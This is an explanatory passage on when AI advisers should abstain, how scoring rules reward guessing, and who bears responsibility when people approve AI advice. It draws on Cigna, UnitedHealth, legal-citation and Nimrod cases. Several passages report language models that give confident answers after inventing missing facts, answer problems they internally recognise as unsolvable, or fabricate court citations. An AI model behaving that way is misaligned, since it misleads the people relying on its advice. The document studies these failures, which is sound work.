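The engineer can still improve on the adviser's 75 per cent, but only with information the adviser did not have. The diagnosis already takes into account the warm water leaving the jacket, so that is no reason to raise the figure. If someone standing next to the pump calls to report that it has stopped, that is new evidence, and the engineer can be nearly certain of the diagnosis, whatever the adviser's record.

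## When should the system decline to advise, and who handles those cases?

A system can avoid giving wrong advice by never advising at all, so a rule for declining has to weigh the mistakes it prevents against the work it passes to people. When the system should decline depends on how serious a mistake would be, how burdensome it is to ask someone else, and how well that person handles the cases that are hard for the system.

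### When a phone call is cheaper than a mistake

In the invented reactor case, suppose that sending a crew to repair the wrong fault costs 100 units and that calling the duty engineer, a process specialist on call, costs 4. Suppose also that correct advice costs nothing and that the duty engineer always finds the right answer. If the adviser's diagnosis has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p) × 100. The adviser should give it only if that is less than the cost of the call:

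(1 − p) × 100 < 4, so p > 0.96

In general, the confidence threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of calling to the cost of wrong advice. This is Chow's rule, named after the researcher who, according to Tan, described the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The adviser's diagnosis had a corrected confidence of 75 per cent, below the 96 per cent threshold, so the adviser should not name a cause.

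The duty engineer will sometimes be wrong. If that happens in 10 per cent of these cases, the expected loss from each call is 4 + 10 = 14 units and the threshold falls to 0.86. Delay adds to that loss too, so the threshold falls further as the vessel heats up.

Chow's rule also treats all wrong advice as equally harmful. Under the costs assumed earlier, a 1 per cent chance of lost cooling was enough to justify cutting the feed. The adviser can be too unsure to send a crew to the pump but sure enough to recommend a protective step that does little harm if it proves unnecessary. A plant therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of advice, and withholding a diagnosis should not prevent anyone from protecting the reactor.

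### Who takes the declined cases

Declining to advise in low-confidence cases reduces the error rate only if the system tends to be less confident when its advice is wrong. Suppose a system would make 100 errors in 1,000 advisories. It declines the 200 cases where it is least confident, and those contain 70 of the errors. Its coverage, the share of cases with advice, is 80 per cent. Its selective risk, the error rate among those cases, is 30 in 800, or 3.75 per cent. Declining 200 cases at random would remove only about 20 errors and leave the selective risk at about 10 per cent.

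A vendor could truthfully advertise the drop from 10 to 3.75 per cent, but somebody still has to decide the other 200 cases:

| Who decides the 200 hard cases | Errors in the 800 | Errors in the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| People who are wrong 20% of the time | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| People who are wrong 35% of the time | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| People who are wrong 40% of the time | 30 | 80 | 110 |

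The people who handle declined cases need testing on those cases in particular, because an engineer who is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall may be wrong much more often on the cases the system declines.

Even 110 errors might be fewer than the plant made before it had the system. If engineers without the system would also be wrong in 40 per cent of the hard cases, and in 5 per cent of the other 800, they would make 80 + 40 = 120 errors. If they were wrong in only 3 per cent of the 800, they would make 104, and the plant would be better off without the system. Like Tan's formula for gates, this comparison assumes that people handle the declined cases as well as they would have if the system had never existed.

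### The price of proving a low error rate

The system's true error rate may differ from the measured 3.75 per cent. If engineers fixed the confidence threshold before seeing the cases, and the cases are independent, 30 errors in 800 support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 5 per cent. If they tried several thresholds on the same cases and kept the best, the claim does not hold, because that threshold may have done well by chance.

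A statistically calibrated gate, as in Tan's procedure, formalises this kind of claim, but strict limits take many cases to prove. The 3/n rule used for the Utah prescriptions approximates an exact calculation. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. A plant therefore needs 299 accepted cases without an error to show a rate below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1 per cent.

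A single error among the accepted cases raises the first figure from 299 accepted cases to 473. The gate also accepts only some cases. At 80 per cent coverage, the plant would have to run about 374 cases to get 299 accepted ones, and experts would have to establish the right answer for each of those.

### Learning to defer

Under Chow's rule, the system refers a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold based on a fixed estimate of the burden of involving someone. Learning to defer also considers the person's accuracy, predicting whether the system or the person is more likely to be right about each case. Developers train it on past cases for which they know the correct answer and what people decided on their own.

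Suppose a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 100 units and calling the duty engineer as a loss of 4. Suppose also that when a thermometer has drifted, the adviser finds the fault 70 per cent of the time and the engineer 55 per cent. The expected loss is 30 units for advising and 4 + 45 = 49 for calling, so the adviser should advise despite its low confidence. For a fouled jacket, suppose the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and the engineer 97 per cent. The expected loss is then 10 units for advising and 4 + 3 = 7 for calling, so the adviser should defer to the engineer.

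Research cited by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* found that advice was more likely to improve on a person's first judgement when the system chose when to abstain based on that person's strengths. But a plant's engineers change every shift, and few of them have diagnosed enough real emergencies to train such a system. Developers also usually test abstention methods by simulation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that these simulations assume people will decide exactly as they would without AI, an assumption their own experiment contradicted.

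### Verify, hold and escalate

Misra and colleagues point out that a system that cannot recommend a fix can still tell people to verify, hold or escalate. Verifying means getting a particular piece of missing information, such as whether the pump is turning. Holding means leaving the plant as it is for now, and escalating means passing the decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. Their distillation-column profile includes a case where the system lacks the authority to change the plant and only escalation is acceptable.

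Holding is dangerous if the plant is getting worse. In the reactor case, a four-minute hold is long enough to trigger the emergency shutdown, even if the engineer then cuts the feed. Verification is also too slow if the walk to the pump takes five minutes, so the engineer would have to cut the feed first and check the pump afterwards. In a design office, by contrast, holding a drawing for a day does little harm.

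Engineers can work out in advance how long a hold stays safe and write that limit into the plant profile.

### What to write down beforehand

An abstention path is the written plan for what happens when the system declines. It needs six parts, filled in here for the invented reactor:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Corrected confidence in the diagnosis is below 96 per cent, or conditions are outside those in the simulator trials. |
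| Reason given | "No diagnosis. The flow meter is suspect, and the vessel is warming faster than in any trial. Loss of cooling, a fouled jacket and a stronger feed all remain possible." |
| Safe state meanwhile | The shift engineer closes the feed valve under the written procedure, because the second thermometer has confirmed the rise. |
| Who is called | The duty engineer, or the shift manager if the duty engineer does not answer within a minute. An operator inspects the pump. |
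| Time limit | If the vessel passes 85°C, or nobody has found the cause after ten minutes, the shift engineer shuts the reactor down. |
| Log entry | The trigger, all readings, the withheld diagnosis, the times of each call and action, and the cause once known. |

Under the abstention rule in the reactor record, the log keeps each withheld diagnosis so that the plant can later check whether the adviser was right to decline. If the withheld diagnoses are nearly always correct, the threshold is too strict.

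TCAS, the aircraft collision warning system, is a good model for deciding when a system should decline to advise. Near the ground, it stops telling pilots to descend. Below roughly 1,000 feet, it gives no avoidance instructions (resolution advisories) at all, although it still shows nearby aircraft. The designers published these conditions, so pilots can learn in advance when to expect no instruction. The conditions depend on the aircraft's height, which the system measures separately, and not on any estimate of whether its advice is right. A plant could similarly block every cooling diagnosis when two of the instruments involved are suspect, however confident the adviser is.

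### How well language models decline

Language models often answer questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Some rested on a false premise, and others lacked essential information. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers also removed necessary facts from ordinary maths and science problems.

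The share of such questions that models declined ranged from nearly all in one set to almost none in a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Some of these models expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, often after inventing the missing facts. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Another language model judged whether each response counted as declining and agreed with human labels in 88 per cent of a sample.

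Those models are now old, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. When the instruction mentioned an object that was not there, the models declined 41.3 per cent of the time. When the instruction could have meant more than one object, they declined only 2.6 per cent of the time. Problems in a plant are usually of this second kind, because the readings fit several faults. In the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning again led to fewer refusals.

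The models may have the information they need to decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but do not reflect this in their answers. A model that declines may still give the wrong reason. *EARS* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models performed poorly at identifying the cause of their uncertainty. A wrong reason could send the operator to the wrong instrument, so the plant's own software should write the reason from the trigger that fired.

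A buyer can easily test an adviser by asking about equipment that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' responses to invented concepts reliably predict how they handle rare real ones. An adviser that confidently diagnoses a fault in an invented pump is likely to be just as confident about an unusual pump the plant does own.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring teaches models to guess. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

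Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first declines the other 30. The second guesses, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. The usual scoring gives the first model 70 points and the second 76, so the model that makes 24 mistakes ranks higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, chosen so that guessing pays only above a stated confidence. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose k points and "I don't know" score 0. A model with probability p of being right expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering. This is zero when p = k/(1 + k). To put that break-even point at a chosen threshold t, set t = k/(1 + k) and solve for k:

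k = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.96 | 24 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 4, the first model still scores 70, while the second scores 76 − 96 = −20. The bottom row matches the reactor's threshold under Chow's rule because, compared with calling the duty engineer, right advice saves 4 units and wrong advice loses 96, a ratio of 96/4 = 24.

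The mathematics shows that guessing maximises the usual score, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from test scores. The tests by Kirichenko and colleagues are consistent with the argument that scoring encourages guessing. They followed one series of models through its stages of training, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention.

A better scoring rule can also serve as a training reward. Some developers trained a separate model for each penalty, which would be awkward for a plant that needs different thresholds for different advice. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow any threshold the user requests. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a penalty encourages a model to decline when unsure, but does not ensure that it can estimate its chance of being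 right accurately.

Buyers can apply the rule without retraining anything. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, with a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer. The products were not told about the penalty, so the scores reflected how they would behave for an ordinary customer.

### How people respond when a system declines

Jabbour and colleagues tested what clinicians do when an AI declines to advise. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. Each clinician worked through three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

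On the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62 per cent of the time. Seeing the wrong predictions reduced this to 50 per cent. Withholding them recovered only part of the loss, and clinicians then left out necessary treatments more often than when they worked alone. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Undertreatment may be the more dangerous error for these patients.

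Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the patient did not have the condition. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so explaining this in advance was apparently not enough. The reactor's message therefore lists the faults that remain possible.

The experiment made the AI look better in one respect than it would in practice. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, but a real system would let some wrong predictions through.

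*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found a more encouraging result with wildlife conservation data. People judged significantly more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. The two results suggest that a plant should keep the withheld diagnosis off the screen and test the wording of the deferral message on its own staff.

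An adviser that always answers may also make its users less willing to admit doubt. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could get an AI answer were less likely to say they didn't know, even when every AI answer was wrong. In a test that asked 812 people hard questions about films, AI advice nearly doubled their confidence, and paying them for accuracy did not restore their willingness to say they didn't know. A plant therefore can't count on its engineers to say they don't know whenever the system should have declined to advise.

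### The Penda Health trial

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI adviser that stays in the background unless it finds a problem. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, a language model checks each stage and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can still overrule.

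*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in early 2025. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among officers with the AI adviser than among those without it. OpenAI, whose model the adviser used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

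A later randomised trial ran from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the adviser and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the adviser, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Recorded diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the adviser, but the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit to patients.

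The officers often disregarded good warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 of the 1,000 fully and 573 partly, and the experts considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases. Limiting interruptions to serious concerns does not guarantee that people will act on them.

Diagnoses that drew no warning could still be wrong. In the earlier study, reviewers found diagnostic errors in 20.5 per cent of visits where the adviser's last rating for the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2 per cent where it was red. Penda added a green tick to show that the check had run, because officers were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. In 2003, the Ohio grid operators could not tell from their silent alarms whether a check had run. But the green, yellow and red ratings include no separate signal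 for "I cannot judge this case". An industrial adviser needs one, because an engineer should respond differently to "no fault found" and "no diagnosis possible".

### Workload and disuse

If an adviser declines too often, the duty engineer may be overwhelmed and the shift engineers may stop consulting it. Suppose the 200 declined cases in the earlier example arise every month and each takes the duty engineer 15 minutes. Together they would take 50 hours a month, more than a full working week. Each call also delays the next, so the penalty for calling would rise above 4 units and Chow's rule would set a lower threshold.

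One faulty meter can also make the adviser decline a dozen diagnoses within minutes, sending a burst of calls to a duty engineer who is already busy with the fault. The software should group these calls into one message. The log would show which triggers fire most often. If half the declined cases come from one unreliable meter, replacing it prevents 100 calls a month without lowering the standard for giving advice.

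The evidence on whether abstention leads to disuse is mixed. Wolczynski and colleagues gave people personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on randomly chosen decisions. Those who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did receive, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own opinions. Those who considered themselves inexperienced tended to accept less. Expertise was self-rated, and nobody's safety was at stake. Still, the result suggests that abstention need not put off experienced engineers but might discourage trainees, who could need a person to consult whenever the adviser declines.

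Too many alerts can have the same effect as too many refusals. Penda found in testing that officers might begin to ignore alerts when the threshold for a problem was too low. It stopped issuing red alerts for many gaps in a patient's history but kept them for missing vital signs. At first, officers with the adviser still left red alerts unresolved at 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same rate at which the records of colleagues without it would have triggered them. After Penda made the adviser more reliable, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers, their rate fell to 20 per cent, while the other group's stayed at 40 per cent.

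Before a plant lowers the threshold because it is getting too many calls, it should work out how many extra mistakes that would let through. If no threshold keeps both the error rate and the number of calls within limits, the adviser is not good enough for that kind of fault, and the plant should remove the fault from the adviser's list and return to the written procedure.

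## Does naming an approver improve decisions or only assign blame?

Supporters of naming an approver expect three benefits. The approver will check more carefully, knowing that a mistake can be traced to them. Others will be able to find out who decided what, and learn from it. Anyone the advice injures will have someone to hold to account. An organisation can get one of these benefits without the others. For example, a signature can make it easy to sue an engineer who never looked at the advice.

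### Whether people check harder when they must answer for the result

People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it, even with a machine, according to Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*. Making one person answerable should counteract that. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite earlier research in which people who were held more accountable often tried harder and made better decisions. Tests of accountability with automated advice have had mixed results.

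*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a flight simulation. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect of accountability therefore seems to depend on what people are accountable for. A company that judges approvers by how many outputs they clear holds them accountable for speed, so it has no reason to expect the same benefit.

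A smaller experiment also supports accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with a computer aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but that difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the results, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. These results leave it unclear whether an employer who assigns responsibility can make someone feel it.

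Kupfer and colleagues tested a reminder like one an organisation might print above a signature box. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose five. The dashboard overrated two unsuitable applicants and underrated one good one for each job. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the more detailed pages.

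| What participants were told | Most detailed pages opened, first job | Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job |
|---|---|---|
| How the dashboard works | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Also that such systems make errors, so they should check | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Also that they were responsible by law and would have to explain their choices | 10.5 | 4.2 |

People in the last group felt more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than people who knew only how the dashboard worked. A warning about errors increased checking. Neither message significantly improved the choices, although people who checked more tended to choose better.

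The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. With about 30 people per group, it could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, and its results are compatible with the reminder leading people to open anywhere from four fewer pages to eight more. The task was also easy, and participants may already have felt responsible because they expected to be evaluated. Still, a plant that can put only one sentence above the signature box should probably use it to describe how the adviser can be wrong.

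Another explanation for the result, from Kupfer and colleagues, is that people perform better when they are held accountable for how they decide than for how things turn out. But in a ten-month forecasting tournament, people held accountable for being right forecast better than people held accountable for their method. That finding may not apply to an engineer who approves a beam, because the engineer may never learn whether the decision was right, while forecasters eventually do.

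Adding a second approver may not help. Skitka's report to NASA includes a study of whether a second crew member prevents automation bias, and Kupfer and colleagues report that crews were as susceptible as people working alone. Telling participants about automation bias and encouraging them to verify the system did improve performance.

### When one person signs thousands of decisions

People in these experiments had only a few decisions to make and enough time to make them, but doctors at health insurers have had far less time. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, doctors at the US insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payments using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each refusal.

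Cigna's PxDx system compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. The refusal letters carried the name and signature of a licensed doctor with legal authority to refuse the claim, but former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the mismatches in batches without seeing patients' records. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

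Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. In its reply to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal court in California let part of that lawsuit continue. The patients' plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. According to Courthouse News, the judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge was deciding only whether the patients had a case to argue. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients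 asked in October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people.

A doctor who wants to check cases properly may not be free to do so. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for refusal. She found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would almost certainly have led Cigna to refuse the baby's epilepsy evaluation. Day says that in late 2020 her managers told her to work faster or risk dismissal.

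Patients are also suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the program's estimate, and that those who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the documents are accurate, staff who disagreed with an estimate had a strong reason to follow it anyway.

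In February 2025, the court allowed claims for breach of contract to continue. In March 2026, it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how the program was built and whether the company meant it to replace doctors. The case has since moved towards a decision on whether the patients can sue as a class.

The Tech Policy Press article *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that people can come to accept AI outputs routinely, especially when they have little time and must meet productivity targets. On this account, approvers may stop checking because of how their employer organises the work, and a more conscientious replacement would face the same pressure.

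### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers have more control over their time, and they know they are responsible for what they file. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that lawyers who get into trouble over AI have broken a long-standing rule that makes them responsible for a filing's accuracy, however they produced it. Many have still filed citations to cases that a language model invented.

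Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. By 23 November 2026, it held 2,334 cases from around the world (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total greatly overstates how often lawyers file such material. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US cases involving a lawyer. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that point.

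Penalties did not stop the increase. KIOS reports that a lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in March 2026, although Vaquill's median for US lawyers was $3,000. AI use has also grown, so the share of lawyers who file without checking may not have risen. Total cases, including those without lawyers, fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, which would mean that fear of punishment contributed little.

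The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a lawyer's clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. As the reviewer, the lawyer had the skill and the means to catch these errors by looking up the cases, and a personal reason to do so.

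Even judges have signed documents containing AI fabrications. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a US appeals court removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case in October 2026. An order from the judge's court, which a law clerk had drafted with an AI tool, had cited a nonexistent decision and quoted declarations from fictitious people.

The database can't show how many lawyers check their citations because they have to sign the filing. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track every fake citation or use of AI in court filings. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate, or how many errors went unnoticed. The cases do show that some lawyers skip even a simple check when they are personally responsible and face penalties.

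### What others can learn from a name

An invented citation is easy to trace because the filing names the lawyer and anyone can search for the cited case. Courts can then ask what went wrong, and Charlotin can count the results. A name is much less useful to someone who cannot find out the reasons for the decision.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a signed letter from Cigna refusing to pay $350 for a blood test, ProPublica reported. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no earlier record of the vitamin deficiency the test was meant to detect. Van Terheyden knew from the signature whom to blame, but the mistake was corrected only when an independent doctor reviewed his records and overturned the refusal, seven months after the test.

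An organisation that waits for complaints will learn little from its records. The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that patients appealed against about 0.2 per cent of refusals and that about 90 per cent of those appeals succeeded. For every 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The insurer could cite 18 known mistakes in 10,000 refusals, while the patients could cite 18 in 20 appeals. Neither figure is the real error rate, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. An independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of all refusals to estimate it.

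Blame can also make it harder to learn from mistakes. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered false citations before a hearing, did not tell the court and then wrongly blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In another case, from February 2026, an appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. A plant could likewise treat an approver who promptly reports a mistake more leniently than one who hides it.

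### The moral crumple zone

Naming an approver gives an injured person someone to hold to account, but it may be the wrong person. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the companies behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

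One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators made serious mistakes, but the control panel had misled them. Blaming the accident on operator error alone would not fix the panel for the next crew.

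The same could happen in the invented reactor case. Suppose the managers have known for months that the cooling-water meter is unreliable and have put off replacing it. The adviser gives a wrong diagnosis, the shift engineer accepts it, and the vessel overheats. The record shows the engineer's name beside the word "accepted", but the decision to put off replacing the meter is in a budget file that investigators may never open. This resembles Green's objection that an oversight rule can shift blame onto the overseer.

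Observers seem to hold a decision-maker slightly more responsible when the adviser was an AI system rather than a person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which observers divided responsibility between an adviser and the decision-maker. When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, the adviser's share averaged 37.8 for a human and 35.7 for an AI system. The difference is tiny, given that individual scores typically varied by about 25 points, so AI advice relieved the decision-maker of almost as much responsibility as human advice did.

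Blame may depend on whether the person disagreed with the AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong tended to reduce this effect.

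This gives an approver a reason to follow the advice whether or not it is right. A radiologist who rejects a correct warning looks careless, while one who accepts a false warning orders another test and rarely ends up in court. The threat of liability could therefore make approvers agree more often instead of checking more. Real jurors would hear experts from both sides and might react differently from the mock jurors, who read short descriptions, but fear of this reaction is enough to affect a radiologist's decisions. An organisation could reduce the pressure by recording the reason for each rejection at the time, along with how often the adviser's warnings have been false.

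### When the maker should share the liability

Courts and lawmakers can decide how to split liability between the user of an AI adviser and its maker. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, analyse this choice with a mathematical model. In the model, the maker sets the system's accuracy and price. The user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into their own judgement, and mistakes harm a third party.

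In the model, users should bear all the liability if they know how accurate the system is. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose each wrong recommendation does €1,000 of damage and the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A user who pays for the damage then expects to lose €50 per use. The maker could reduce the error rate to 2 per cent by spending €10 per use. That would cut the user's expected loss by €30, so the user would pay up to €30 more for the better system, which gives the maker a reason to build it.

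Now suppose users wrongly believe the error rate is already 2 per cent. They will pay nothing extra for the improvement, so the maker has no reason to spend the €10. If the maker had to pay half of the damage, the improvement would reduce its expected bill from €25 to €10 per use. The €15 saving would exceed the €10 cost, so the maker would improve the system even though its customers had not noticed the problem.

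Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that sharing liability can be beneficial when users overestimate a system. Sharing limits how much the maker profits from the users' mistake, and may also lead users to put more effort into their own judgement. People often do trust automated advice too much, so the model gives a reason not to make the approver bear all the liability. But it does not show what share would suit a particular industry, and an employed engineer differs from the model's user because the engineer's employer buys the system.

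### The Nimrod and the duty holders

The British armed forces have tried making a senior person answer for a whole system. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009, *The Nimrod Review*, an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe.

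The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades. A few years before the crash, the defence company BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe enough to use. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and QinetiQ had supported the work without checking it properly.

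As with the Hyatt Regency drawings, several organisations had approved the work and none had made sure that it was right. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name and called for clearer personal responsibility. In 2010, the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. Under its rules, named senior officers called duty holders answer personally for the risk to life from the aircraft in their command. A duty holder must reduce that risk as far as reasonably practicable. If the remaining risk is more than they have authority to accept, they must refer it to a more senior duty holder or stop the flying.

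Duty holders answer for whether the aircraft, its crews and its maintenance are safe together, and they have the authority to ground it, but they do not approve every repair. This arrangement makes it harder to leave all the blame with the last mechanic who signed a form. Its effect on flight safety is hard to measure because fatal accidents are rare and the forces have also changed their aircraft and procedures since 2006.

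### Whether to name the signer, the owner or both

Some financial regulators also favour responsibility for the whole system. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, doubt the value of having a person in the loop and suggest that retaining overall accountability is more important. This makes sense for a bank whose software handles more cases than its staff could read. At Cigna, a named executive could have answered for the list of approved tests and the 1.2-second average, which no individual doctor controlled.

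Naming only the owner of a system would leave a gap in a control room. The plant manager is asleep when the reactor starts to warm, and only the shift engineer knows that the pump was making a strange noise an hour ago. A plant can name both people and give each responsibility for what they control:

| Question | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Was it reasonable to act on this advice, given what the control room knew? | The signer |
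| Did the signer look at the evidence and report any doubts? | The signer |
| Had anyone tested the adviser on cases like this one? | The owner |
| Was the signer trained, and did they have enough time? | The owner |
| Why was the faulty meter still in use? | The owner |

The owner should be someone who can spend money and withdraw the adviser from use. If the plant names a data scientist who can do neither, it has only added a second person to blame. The owner and the approver may also each assume the other has checked, so the plant should write down who checks what before an accident happens.

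### What makes a signature meaningful

A signature is evidence that advice is right only if the approver is more likely to refuse wrong advice than right advice. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If the approver signs everything, 5 per cent of the signed recommendations are wrong. Refusing one in ten at random leaves that rate at about 5 per cent. If the approver instead refuses 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of the right ones, 20 of the 951 signed recommendations are wrong, or 2.1 per cent.

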